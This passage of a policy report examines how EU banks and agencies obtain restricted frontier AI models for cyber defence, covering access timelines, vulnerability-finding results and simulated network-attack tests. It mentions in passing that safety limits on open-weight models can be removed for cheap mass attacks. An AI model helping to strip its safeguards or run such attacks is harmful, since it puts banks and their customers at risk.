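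But a bank without access to a restricted model can't test it on the platform, because users have to arrange their own access. The platform is for testing how useful models are, so it is separate from the EU's planned capacity to evaluate models' risks, which the European Commission expects to be working in 2027.

### Repairing software that everyone uses

Several of the Commission's measures would help even firms that never get access to a restricted model. The Commission wants ENISA to prepare the EU's vulnerability database and reporting systems for many more flaws. It also wants member states to update their rules for people who report flaws, and companies to get common guidance on which patches to install first.

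The largest new measure concerns open-source software. The Commission cites a report by Black Duck, which sells tools for checking such software, that found open-source components in 98% of the code it examined. ENISA would list the components that critical infrastructure relies on most and match their maintainers with governments, EU bodies or companies that volunteer as sponsors. A large bank might lend a maintainer two engineers or pay for time on an AI model. ENISA would also catalogue AI services that help to fix flaws.

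Many important open-source projects have only a few maintainers, some of them unpaid. A model that sends them 200 bug reports in a week may make their work harder unless someone also helps fix the bugs. But once they fix a flaw, companies in all 27 member states can install the patch for free, and no foreign government can take it back. The main uncertainty is whether enough sponsors will volunteer, since each would pay for work that mostly benefits others.

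The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve could also help. The EU pays private companies in the reserve to be available after a large attack. The Commission encouraged governments to use the reserve's spare capacity to scan critical infrastructure and simulate attacks on it.

### The Grand Challenge

The Commission also wants to support an AI system that helps security teams with every stage of fixing a flaw. According to the Action Plan, AI has become better at finding flaws than at fixing them, which favours attackers. The planned Grand Challenge would bring together AI and security companies, researchers, infrastructure operators and open-source developers, who would test the most promising systems in realistic conditions.

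An American competition suggests that this is possible but slow. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023. In the final, held two years later, the teams' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them. If the European challenge took as long, it would produce its best systems around the end of 2028. European firms can use the American systems in the meantime, because DARPA had the finalists publish their code.

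This is separate from the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission has already awarded to a consortium called EUROPA. EUROPA will get time on European supercomputers to build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages. The model could help a Slovenian hospital or a Greek ministry, but it won't necessarily be good at finding flaws in an operating system.

### Progress by 4 December

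The Commission and ENISA set themselves deadlines in the last quarter of 2026 for five measures: the Blueprint, the testing platform, the open-source pilot, the challenge on repairing flaws and new training for security staff. By 4 December there was no public sign that any was complete, though the quarter had almost four weeks left.

ENISA moved faster on guidance. On 7 July, the same day as the Action Plan, it published recommendations for dealing with attacks at machine speed, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era, the view of ENISA* (2026). ENISA described them as a first version that it would refine with member states.

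On 30 November, von der Leyen appeared with a "blueprint" from Jim Hagemann Snabe, her special envoy for industrial AI. It contains ten initiatives to strengthen European industry, including a plan to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. It is different from the blueprint the Commission promised in July, which is a guide to restricted models.

### How member states responded

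The Action Plan did not need national governments' approval, but much of it depends on their money and staff. When the EU's telecommunications ministers met in Brussels on 1 December, Virkkunen said they clearly agreed that Europe had to build more computing infrastructure and reduce its dependence, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026).

Formally, ministers only took note of a progress report on the Cloud and AI Development Act, as TASR's *Ministerstvo* reported. The Commission proposed the Act in June to expand European data centres and give frontier AI projects priority access to the EU's computing power. Ministers must still agree a common position on it, a step they took the same day for a law on mobile satellite services. Parliament must also agree before the Act can become binding.

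Governments also want different things from the law. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said Europe had to catch up in developing frontier models, while Poland's Dariusz Standerski called for more investment and automated responses to cyberattacks, UA.News reported. Slovakia wants smaller states to get a fair share of investment and computing power. Greece wants data centres spread evenly and more European control "without isolationism", according to Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου* (2026). A government that hopes for its own data centre may be reluctant to pay for one large project in France or Germany.

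Funding problems have already delayed the EU's €30 billion plan for seven AI gigafactories, very large computing centres where companies could train advanced models. In late October the agency in charge postponed the deadline for bids for the second time because member states needed longer to finish their budgets and commit funds, according to Mitk's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ* (2026). Yet António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, made dependence on the United States and China the main theme of their AI discussion in Dublin on 13 November. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told governments to stop blaming the EU for losing the race if they missed their own deadlines.

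### Mistral, SPRIND and the gap with American models

Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. The main thing it can offer European banks is control, because customers can run its models on their own servers. The Madrid bank could search its payment code without sending it to an outside company, and a foreign government couldn't cut off its access to the model overnight. BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, signed a contract in 2024 for all of Mistral's commercial models.

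Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, met the EU's finance ministers on 9 July, just over a week after the American models became available again. The timing helped him, because the shutdown had strengthened the case for a European supplier. But the Eurogroup has no budget to buy models for banks, so Mistral still has to win each bank as a customer.

It is unclear how well Mistral's models would do the work that banks want from Mythos 5. A fair comparison would give both models the same code, tools, time and computing power, then count the real flaws each found. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in hacking exercises, but nobody appears to have published comparable results for Mistral's best model. Scores on general coding tests are a poor substitute, since a model can write good programs and still be bad at combining several small flaws into an attack.

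European leaders accept that there is a gap. Von der Leyen said that Europe "may be behind in building the frontier models", and Wildberger's remark in Brussels implied the same. Neither estimated how long it would take to catch up.

Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, also runs a competition called Next Frontier AI, with up to €125 million for teams that want to build new AI laboratories in Europe. The Commission is working with France and Germany on a joint research effort, the European Frontier AI Initiative.

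These sums are small for the task. The Commission estimated in the Action Plan that Europe would need "hundreds of billions" of euros, mostly from private investors, to develop its own frontier models. The Commission's €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity is at most a thousandth of that. The proposed EU fund for technology shares is meant to attract larger sums, but the Commission was still consulting governments about whether to create it.

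### Whether the plan is too weak and too late

The Action Plan only makes recommendations, which leaves it open to criticism. A developer can ignore the Blueprint, a company can decline to sponsor open-source software, and a government can decline to pay its share of the costs. But a binding law would have taken years to pass, and it would not have let the Commission overrule an American export ban. Voluntary terms are quicker to write and can change with each new model. They are useful only if developers accept them, so the Blueprint should be judged by whether it gets any organisation a model that it would not otherwise have had.

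The criticism that European models would arrive too late is stronger. Anthropic warned in the spring that attackers could have similar tools within six to twelve months. No European programme was likely to produce a rival to Mythos 5 by then, so banks can't count on one for the flaws they have to find this winter. The case for building European models rests on their value over the next decade. If American developers keep restricting their best models, Europe will face the same problem with each new release. Catching up will also cost more the longer Europe waits, as the Commission pointed out.

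A European model would still leave some dependence on the United States. Mistral trains its models on chips from the American company Nvidia, and Washington controls exports of those too. A ban on chip exports would take longer to do harm, because data centres could keep using the chips they have, but it could stop them from expanding.

A European model would not make every EU country equally secure. In March 2020 France and Germany held back face masks that other member states needed. If France had the only European model able to find zero-day vulnerabilities, its government might want French banks and ministries to use it first. Poland would then depend on France instead of the United States. EU law would give Poland better ways to object, but they might be too slow to help during an attack.

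Publishing the model openly would avoid this, since every country could keep a copy. But criminals could get one too, and nobody could withdraw the model afterwards. EUROPA's model is to be open source, so if it became as good at hacking as Mythos 5, the Commission would have to decide whether to restrict it, as Anthropic had to in April. Restricting it would protect Europeans from misuse, but some of them would again have to ask for access.

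## Whether firms need the restricted models to defend themselves

European banks will spend this winter with the AI tools they can get now. How much a bank loses by doing without a restricted model depends on what is slowing down its repairs. Somebody has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real and dangerous, write a fix, and install the fix on every machine that runs the program. Who does each job depends on who wrote the software:

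| Step | The bank's own code | Shared software |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | The bank's staff | The supplier, a volunteer maintainer or anyone else who searches |
| Confirm it | The bank's staff | The supplier or maintainer |
| Write a fix | The bank's programmers | The supplier or maintainer |
| Install the fix | The bank | The bank, or the company that runs the system for it |

A restricted model is most useful for finding flaws, and it can also help confirm them and draft fixes. The firm still has to decide when a system, such as the one that handles payments, can go offline for an update.

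### Finding flaws

The best public evidence that restricted models are better at finding vulnerabilities comes from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Early in 2026, Anthropic searched its code for two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6, a generally available model, and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla then searched with Mythos Preview, and the April release of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the second search may have covered more of the code and Mozilla had learned from the first how to use a model for this work. But that experience alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference.

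By contrast, the search with Mythos Preview found one new vulnerability in curl, a program for transferring data that many other products contain. Curl's maintainers had already spent months searching its about 170,000 lines with AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, and had fixed over 200 bugs, according to CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*.

This better supports the view that a firm can get much of the benefit of the latest models by using ordinary tools thoroughly, although CPO Magazine takes it as a reason why firms need those models. Curl is a favourable case, though, because it is small and its maintainers know it well. If the large bank in Madrid has a loan program that three people wrote in 2004 and nobody has ever searched with AI, the results would probably look more like Firefox's. The bank could still start with ordinary tools, and fixing the first few hundred flaws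 might take its programmers months.

AISLE, which sells one of these tools, argued that smaller models could do some of what Mythos Preview had done. It showed eight other models, some of them small and free to download, a piece of code from the operating system FreeBSD in which Mythos Preview had found a flaw. All eight spotted it. But AISLE had already done the hardest part by picking the right lines out of a huge program. A model that recognises a flaw when someone points to it may also wrongly report flaws in safe code.

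Nearly nine in ten significant banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. That figure covers everything from drafting emails to writing software, so it does not measure how many banks use AI to search their code.

### Confirming that a flaw is real

A model can write a bug report in minutes, but an engineer may need a day to check it. In a May progress report, Anthropic said that outside security companies had checked about 1,750 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious. At the same rates, 500 such reports would give the Madrid bank about 450 real flaws, about 310 of them serious, and its staff would have to check all 500 to find them. These results are worse than those from the small sample Anthropic published in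 April, in which reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

Curl's maintainers did worse. They received five reports of supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities and accepted one, which they considered minor.

The model can do some of the checking itself by trying to exploit the flaw in a test copy of the program. A working attack shows that the flaw is real. Restricted models are much better at this. Carlini and colleagues tried to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks, in a test setup without some of the browser's normal protections. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A bank that can repair only 50 flaws a month would benefit greatly from knowing which ones an attacker could use.

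### Fixing and installing

By late May Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75 of them. Many had received the reports only recently, so the share has probably risen since, but the model was finding flaws much faster than people could repair them. ECB researchers described the same problem at banks in November, according to Kurir's *Veštačka inteligencija ubrzava sajber napade*. They said AI helps banks find and patch flaws sooner, but new ones appear so quickly that IT staff struggle to fix them before attackers strike.

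In her 1 October speech *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 2026), Christine Lagarde, who heads both the ECB and the ESRB, gave one reason for the delay. Financial firms have to test a fix before installing it in an essential service, whereas attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it (ECO, *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial*, 2026).

The Madrid bank might need four days to find a flaw, three to confirm it, five to fix it and 18 to test and install the fix, or 30 days in all. If a restricted model cut finding and confirming to one day each, the total would fall to 25 days. If the bank instead halved the time it spends on testing and installing, which it could do without Anthropic's permission, the total would fall to 21. But faster installation wouldn't help with flaws that the bank would never find without the model, like the one in OpenBSD that survived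 for 27 years.

Old systems set a harder limit on how much the models can help firms defend themselves. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that the impact would be greatest where firms can't easily patch legacy systems. If the company that wrote a bank's ledger program has closed, Mythos 5 might find flaws in the program that nobody can fix. The bank would then have to isolate or replace it. Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026) noted that the ECB had already told banks in July to modernise ageing technology.

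AI can still help protect software like this. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, includes faster threat detection and incident response among the defensive uses of frontier models. A model that monitors the ledger's network traffic for intruders may not need to be good at inventing attacks, so an ordinary one may be enough.

### The bank's own code and its suppliers' software

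A savings bank that writes no software of its own depends on others to fix almost everything it runs, so it would gain little from operating a restricted model itself.

The Madrid bank would gain more, because it also has in-house code. Attackers can get copies of most shared software, but they usually can't read a bank's private code. If they steal it or probe it patiently from outside, they may find flaws in the systems that move money, where nobody else has looked for them. Operational access is therefore most valuable to large banks with a lot of in-house code, and to suppliers such as the one in Vienna.

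A bank that rents its computers from a large technology supplier may already get some of the benefit of a restricted model without knowing it. Suppliers with privileged access can use frontier models to protect their clients' systems as well as their own, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). To limit the damage if one of these suppliers fails, the ECB suggested mapping banks' technology suppliers to find where banks depend on the same one.

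A supplier with the best model can still be slow to repair its products. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies and to find "quick and dirty" answers. Even if the Madrid bank is the first to find a flaw in a program it has licensed, it can't rewrite the program. It can report the flaw, add protection around the program and wait for the supplier to fix it. For shared software, pressure on slow suppliers might therefore protect banks more than access to Mythos 5 would.

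### What the hacking tests measure

Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over completely in 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. In April, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the Institute tested soon afterwards, completed all 32 in two of ten.

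Lagarde used the same test in her October speech to show how fast the models were improving. Models released in late 2025 had completed about a third of the steps, she said, and the latest ones completed them all. In these first tests, though, they usually failed to finish.

Ten attempts are too few to show which of the two models is better. OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale, with safeguards that block some security work, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview for selected organisations. So by May a restricted model no longer had a clear lead over one on general sale in this kind of attack. For an ordinary bank, the difference between the two was how much security work each developer would let it do.

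The simulated network had no security team watching it, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, so the Institute couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. Defences could make a large difference, because the attack has 32 steps and the defender doesn't have to stop every one. An attacker who gets one try at each step and succeeds 97% of the time will complete all 32 about 38% of the time. If better monitoring and a divided network cut the success rate to 90%, the attacker will finish only about 3% of the time. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because real attackers can often try again.

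The test provides little evidence of how well a model repairs software, but a bank could use the skill it measures by having the model attack a copy of the bank's network. A model could run such an exercise every month, while the simulated attacks that DORA requires may be three years apart. For a large bank, that may be as strong a reason to want such a model as its ability to find individual flaws.

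### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model helps defenders only until attackers get something similar. The best European evidence on how long that takes is the ECB's November study, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Gardó, Klaus, Pistorius and Wendelborn, 2026). It compares American, Chinese and European models on cost and on cybersecurity test scores collected on 11 November. It also uses public records of cyberattacks and the incident reports that banks file under DORA.

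Chinese models matched Mythos Preview on the simpler tests four months after its release in April, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Only the most advanced models could do the harder ones. American developers generally moved first, Chinese ones tended to catch up within months, and European ones progressed more slowly.

An organisation that received Mythos Preview in April therefore had a lead of about four months on simple flaws, until around August, when others could do similar work with a Chinese model. Anthropic had estimated in the spring that attackers would take six to twelve months to catch up. A bank that first qualified under Anthropic's October scheme would have started about two months too late for these simple flaws, but could still get ahead on the hardest ones.

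Many of the Chinese models are open-weight. Kurir reported that users can remove their safety limits, which makes them suitable for cheap attacks on a massive scale. But the Madrid bank could run one on an isolated server to search its payment code, if its board accepted a Chinese model. The four months are therefore also a rough estimate of how long a bank without Mythos Preview had to wait for a substitute that could handle simpler work.

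Test scores may exaggerate how close the models are in ability. The tasks are often public, and developers can train a model to do well on them. A model that matches Mythos Preview on 200 short exercises could be much worse at finding a flaw in two million lines of old banking code.

The ECB publication shared Vujčić's view that attackers might have the advantage for now. Besides the costs and restrictions he mentioned, it noted that banks take longer to get decisions approved and that cheap AI agents let less skilled people launch attacks. Lagarde also expected attackers to benefit in the short and medium term, even if AI eventually strengthens defences.

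The study's attack records are weak evidence for any of this. They come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which collects publicly reported attacks that have a political side or affect critical infrastructure. It leaves out many criminal ransomware attacks, which savings banks have good reason to fear. Its criteria were also widened in February 2023, so some of the increase since then may come from counting more kinds of attack, and recent attacks can take a while to appear. The DORA data cover banks directly, but only since the start of 2025. The ECB noted that no cyber incident had yet become a crisis for the euro area's banking system as a whole.

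### FINMA's warning about access for everyone

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the Bundesbank's officials. According to Clubic, it warned that wide and immediate access to Mythos would be a risk to the financial system. If many organisations had such a powerful attack tool before proper defences existed, it could overwhelm incident response teams. Switzerland is outside the EU, so FINMA has no authority over banks there, but Swiss banks run much of the same software as EU banks and have close links with them.

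Even if nobody misused the model, a sudden release could overwhelm software suppliers and small banks. If 300 banks received Mythos 5 at once and all searched the same accounting program, a supplier with ten engineers could get thousands of reports within a week, most of them duplicates. If it then published 80 patches in a fortnight, attackers could study them while small banks were still deciding which to install first. The maintainers who had fixed 75 of 530 flaws by late May were already behind, and far fewer organisations had the model then.

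But the flaws exist whether or not a bank looks for them, and the ECB's figures suggest that attackers will soon have a capable model. Delay helps only if suppliers and banks use the time to fix flaws. FINMA's warning is therefore most convincing as advice to give access first to suppliers and maintainers, then to large banks with their own code, and then to anyone else with the staff to deal with the results. A European list that gave every bank access on the same day would go against that advice.

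### The comparison that nobody has made

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between firms that have a restricted model and similar firms that don't. American banks with early access rushed to fix scores of weaknesses, but it isn't known how many of them GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model would also have found. No public data show how many flaws Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 flagged in a bank's own code, how many of those were false alarms, or how many hours staff spent on each.

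Comparing JPMorganChase with a savings bank in Bavaria would not show whether Mythos Preview improves a bank's defences, because the American bank would be better defended with or without it. Counting successful attacks wouldn't work well either, since they are rare. If 2% of banks suffered a serious attack each year and a restricted model halved that rate, a study would need about 2,300 banks with the model and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference, but the ECB directly supervises only about 110 banks.

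A smaller study could measure repairs directly. Twenty banks could search similar programs, ten using Mythos 5 and ten using the best tool on general sale, with equal numbers of staff and over the same three months. Researchers would count the serious flaws each bank confirmed and the days it took to install fixes, then hire one outside team to attack all twenty banks. The ECB could start with less effort by adding a question to the IT questionnaire it has moved to February 2027, asking each bank which AI models it uses to search its code.

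## Who has obtained access, when and by which channel

European public bodies have had more success than banks in obtaining restricted models. By 4 December ENISA could test Mythos 5, and several national cyber agencies could use OpenAI's models for security work. No commercial bank in the euro area appears to have publicly confirmed running a restricted model on its own systems.

The table lists the main arrangements. Entries marked "reported" rest on unnamed sources or a passing mention in the press.

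| Date in 2026 | Recipient | Model | What it got | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | JPMorganChase | Mythos Preview | Operational access | Project Glasswing |
| By 11 April | BSI, Germany | Mythos Preview | Briefing | Its own contact with Anthropic |
| April | AI Security Institute, Britain | Mythos Preview | Evaluation access | Its own contact with Anthropic |
| By early May | European Commission | Mythos Preview | Briefing | Its own talks with Anthropic |
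| By mid-May | Three Japanese banks (reported) | Mythos Preview | Access of an unspecified kind | Followed a meeting between the US and Japanese governments |
| May | Financial Stability Board | Mythos Preview | Promise of a briefing | Its chair, Andrew Bailey |
| By 1 June | British financial institutions (reported) | Mythos Preview | Access of an unspecified kind | Unknown |
| About 1 June | ENISA | Mythos Preview | An offer, which lapsed within two weeks | Glasswing, after talks with the Commission |
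| Early June | Euroclear and (reported) SWIFT, Belgium | Mythos Preview | Promise of operational access | Glasswing |
| June | NATO | Mythos Preview | A place in the programme | Glasswing |
| By 10 September | ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | Evaluation access | OpenAI |
| By 10 September | ENISA | Mythos 5 | Evaluation access | The Commission's talks with Anthropic |
| By 17 November | ENISA and the French, German and Polish cyber agencies | OpenAI's cybersecurity models | Use for authorised security work | OpenAI's Daybreak programme |
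| By 17 November | NATO | OpenAI's cybersecurity models | Operational access | Daybreak |

Germany's BSI was in contact with Anthropic within four days, while ENISA took five months to get a Mythos model it could test. Most of the public bodies on the list obtained something for their own use, but no EU government or institution is known to have obtained operational access for a bank.

### How ENISA got Mythos 5

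The Commission and Anthropic met four or five times in the spring without reaching a deal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Commission officials flew to San Francisco in the last week of May to ask for access in person, and that weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. An ENISA spokesperson confirmed the offer but said "the conditions are still being agreed".

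Neither side disclosed the difficulty. The Next Web guessed that they were negotiating over where to keep data, which systems ENISA could test and how far it could share its findings with member states. A restriction on sharing would hurt small countries most. If ENISA found a flaw in a program that Latvian hospitals run, it could warn Latvia only if its agreement with Anthropic allowed it.

The offer was almost certainly for Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 came out about a week later. It ended with the American order of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered even cyber defenders from America's international partners, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. The order did not mention Mythos Preview, and some Glasswing members kept that model, but ENISA learned that it could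 no longer have access, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Anthropic did not explain why ENISA was treated differently.

Some press reports in June and July counted ENISA among the organisations with restricted access through Glasswing. They were probably describing the offer of Mythos Preview, since ENISA had confirmed only an offer. The confusion between offer and access lasted into September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says that access was granted three months earlier, but also describes months of wrangling over what it would include.

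On 10 September Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for digital affairs, confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Selected partners had received the model three months earlier. Techzine reported that the American ban lasted 18 days but had longer effects, because at first only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and the model was already one version behind when the Commission announced the agency's access. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, with improvements in cybersecurity and biology, to verified organisations on 1 September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

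The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed how ENISA's copy of the model is configured. If ENISA's copy refuses to write working attacks and a bank's copy does not, ENISA's results will understate what the bank's copy can do.

European politicians had pressured Anthropic. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access. Parliament's internal market committee invited the company to a hearing, but it declined because of the short notice. The Commission's new powers over AI developers began on 2 August. But Anthropic had widened access for other defenders by late August, so ENISA might have got the model anyway. The Commission has not said which of these mattered more.

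### The White House's objection

In the spring the White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. According to Clubic, officials feared that wide distribution of a model that can write working attacks would lead to misuse, and they thought the larger group lacked the necessary secure facilities, access controls and supervision. Other press coverage mentioned a shortage of computing power. A European bank could address the security concern by building a better facility, but it could not fix a shortage of computing power at Anthropic.

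The public evidence for this objection is second-hand. Clubic names no source for it, and The Star was repeating earlier reporting by Bloomberg. The claim is still believable because the government openly took a much harsher step in June. Washington did not object to the model itself. Clubic reported that the National Security Agency was already using it and that the US Treasury had asked for access to check its own systems.

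On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations, more than twice the number the White House had reportedly opposed. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Officials may have dropped their objection or won stricter conditions, but neither side has published the terms.

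The ban that the government ordered on 12 June went further than its objection in the spring. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, Quartz (2026) reported, and on 30 June it lifted the ban. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was returning to customers worldwide by 2 July.

Since October the government and Anthropic have together reviewed applications for the highest tier of the company's access scheme. A European applicant can deal with this more easily than with a limit on numbers, because it can at least present its own case. But the government still has the power it used in June.

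### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI offered Europeans access while Anthropic was withholding it. In May George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and member states. He promised to help European institutions and businesses get defensive tools through an "EU Cyber Action Plan", according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*. OpenAI's plan is not connected with the Commission's Action Plan of July.

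OpenAI then offered European banks GPT-5.5 to test their systems, analyse code and simulate attacks. CPO Magazine reported that it also promised EU organisations GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. The second offer was worth more because banks could already buy the ordinary GPT-5.5.

This was probably the best option available to the large bank in Madrid in May. GPT-5.5 had done almost as well as Mythos Preview in the British hacking tests, and the bank didn't have to wait for talks between Brussels and Anthropic. But Payment Expert names no bank that accepted the offer, so it is hard to tell how much the offer changed in practice.

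Mistral was another possible supplier for European banks. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported in May that the company was in talks with banks about a cybersecurity model of its own. The Next Web named BNP Paribas as Mistral's partner in developing one.

OpenAI also moved faster with ENISA. The New Indian Express reported that Regnier had confirmed the agency received the company's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it got Mythos 5. Astra came out on 3 September, so ENISA had it within about a week. The contrast with Anthropic's five months is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI was also releasing Astra to ordinary customers. Giving a public agency a model that is about to go on sale is a smaller decision than giving it one the developer keeps from the public.

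By October ENISA was also testing how well Mistral's models could find, fix and exploit flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). The agency can therefore compare models from three developers. If it gives them the same tasks and publishes the results, European banks will have a much better idea of what they lose by choosing Mistral.

### What the agencies have done with OpenAI's models

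OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives selected defenders its models for security work. ENISA, France's ANSSI, the German and Polish cyber agencies and Ukraine all had access by mid-November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. France, Germany and Poland therefore each obtained a model they could use on their own. But OpenAI gave ENISA, an EU agency, the same kind of access, so this is not evidence that national talks work better than joint ones.

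Beyond testing, ENISA has used this access to review 27 software projects with CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions (Zorz, 2026, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*). Of the AI-flagged issues that maintainers had assessed, they confirmed 95%. Outside companies confirmed a similar share, 91%, for Mythos Preview, but the two groups of flaws may not be comparable. Any firm that uses one of the 27 projects can install the fixes without access to the model.

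### NATO's arrangement

In June NATO confirmed that it was joining Anthropic's Project Glasswing, CPO Magazine reported. On 17 November, during a defence technology conference in Izmir, Turkey, OpenAI announced that NATO was using its models through Daybreak (The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*). NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks, manages the arrangement.

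NATO's staff use the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm flaws and test repairs. They have used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month, counting both input and output. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, this is equivalent to 30 billion lines, though the models probably read much of the same material many times. The figure is evidence of heavy use, but it does not measure how many flaws NATO has repaired.

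NATO could act as one applicant because it wanted the models for its own networks. It did not have to decide whether a Spanish bank or a Polish hospital should get access first, which is the hardest part of an EU request on behalf of firms. NATO's arrangement is no substitute for an EU one, because OpenAI provides access to NATO's core institutions, not to companies in its member states, and four EU countries (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) are not in the alliance.

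### Whether any euro-area bank had access

On 21 April, three people familiar with the plan told Reuters that Anthropic would soon give European banks access to Mythos, according to CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*. One thought this could happen within days. Another expected it to take days or weeks because Anthropic had to check that the rollout was secure. Several more American banks had access by then, and one source said Bank of America had been testing the model from the start.

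The plan was evidently delayed. On 8 July, Cyprus Mail reported that access limits still excluded euro-area banks, five weeks after Anthropic gave about 150 new organisations access.

Some of those organisations were in the EU. The Financial Times published a list of countries based on one unnamed source, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces it. The list includes France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden, but none of the 13 states that have joined the EU since 2004. It may be incomplete, though it is consistent with the worry that a developer will choose organisations in large and rich countries first. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

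Euroclear, the Belgian company that settles trades in shares and bonds, confirmed on 4 June that it was getting Mythos, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026). The Belgian newspaper De Tijd reported that SWIFT, whose network carries payment messages between banks, was getting it too. Banks in every EU country depend on both companies, so searching their systems for vulnerabilities protects many banks at once.

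Euroclear's main operating company holds a Belgian banking licence, so in a strict legal sense Anthropic had promised the model to at least one bank in the euro area. But Euroclear doesn't compete with the Madrid bank for deposits or loans, and reports that euro-area banks had no access were clearly about ordinary lenders. It is uncertain whether Euroclear could use the model before the American order arrived eight days later.

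Since October, ordinary banks have been able to apply to Anthropic for access. One may have succeeded without announcing it, since a bank gains little by telling attackers which tools it uses. The lack of any announcement by 4 December is therefore weak evidence that no bank had access, but it means there is no public example of a euro-area lender for which either a joint or a national approach worked.

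### How a firm applies

For the June expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic looked for organisations whose code attackers could exploit with catastrophic results. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people each. Every organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

These criteria suit a payment network or a maker of hospital equipment, but a savings bank would not meet them. The supplier in Vienna whose loan program runs in 60 banks probably would not either. For future expansions, Anthropic planned to favour additional providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of important open-source software and safety testers.

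The second route is the Cyber Verification Program, whose three tiers opened in October. To test whether an intruder could get from its website to its payment system, the Madrid bank would need the middle tier, Red Team Access.

Price is unlikely to stop a large bank from using Mythos Preview. Glasswing members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to The Next Web. If the Madrid bank's payment system has two million lines of code, at ten tokens a line, the model could read all of it once for $500. Reading it 100 times and producing 100 million tokens of analysis would cost about $62,500, which is less than many banks pay a senior engineer in a year and less than the cost of the engineers who check the results.

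A firm that doesn't qualify can still buy Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses the company's latest publicly available models to search code and suggest repairs. Trusted security teams can also ask for the tools Anthropic built to help Glasswing members find flaws faster. These tools may be useful even without a restricted model, because security teams often lose time organising searches and sorting the results.

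OpenAI opened a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. Daybreak is for "authorized security work", which covers the tasks NATO's staff carry out. A bank would presumably be authorized to test its own network, but it would need permission to attack a supplier's.

Both companies' checks favour firms that already have good security teams. ENISA (2026) warned in July that small and medium-sized businesses might need extra guidance and help getting the latest models.

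### Whether Britain did better

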